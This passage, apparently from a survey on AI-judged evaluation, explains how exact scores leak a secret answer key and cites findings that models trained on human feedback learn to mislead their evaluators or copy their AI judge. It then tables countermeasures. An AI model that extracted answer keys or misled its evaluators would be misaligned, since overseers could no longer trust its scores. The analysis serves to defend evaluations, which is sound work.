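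Even good secret answers become less effective with use, because every published score reveals something about them. With 200 four-option questions and an exact score after each attempt, a team could recover the whole answer key in about 400 attempts by changing one answer at a time. Limiting the number of attempts and rounding the scores would slow this down, and replacing the questions would stop it.

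Dietz's exception for human judgment seems too narrow, because future events and laboratory measurements are also outside the loop if the system can't influence them. The still-unknown answer to a forecasting question is as hard to copy as a human verdict. The exception also seems too generous, because a generator can learn people's tastes. Zhou cites a 2025 paper in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Fresh human ratings can still reveal that a system has copied its AI judge, but they can't rule out that it has also learned to persuade people.

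The best choice depends on which failure the developer expects:

| Method | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trusted members | Groups that vote for themselves, and fake identities | Simulations of file sharing, where users could check the files | Backfires if a trusted member belongs to the group |
| Human scores as a fallback | Rankings that drift from people's views | A demonstration with two people and six models | Human time, and those people's biases |
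| Sampling instead of keeping the top output | An early lead that grows by luck | One simulation with honest members | Slower improvement |
| Reference data in training | One style taking over | Theorems and a test on images | Limits good changes too, and keeps the data's old habits |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | Drift far from the original outputs | An exact formula for the ideal case | Limits good changes too, and needs outside data to set |
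| Panel of judges | One judge's separate mistakes | Helps with untrained outputs, much less after training | Several judgments per output, and more good work rejected |
| Alternating rewards | Loss of variety | A theorem, with mixed results on images | No gain in correctness |
| Judge that answers first | Approval of plausible mistakes | Strong in school maths, mixed in programming | A judge that can solve the task, and answers that a program can compare |
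| Mechanical checks and separate roles | Broken changes and access to stored answers | One field report | Misses faults that nobody wrote a check for |
| Fresh human ratings | Systems that have copied their judge | The simulation with UMBRELA | A new round of labelling each time |
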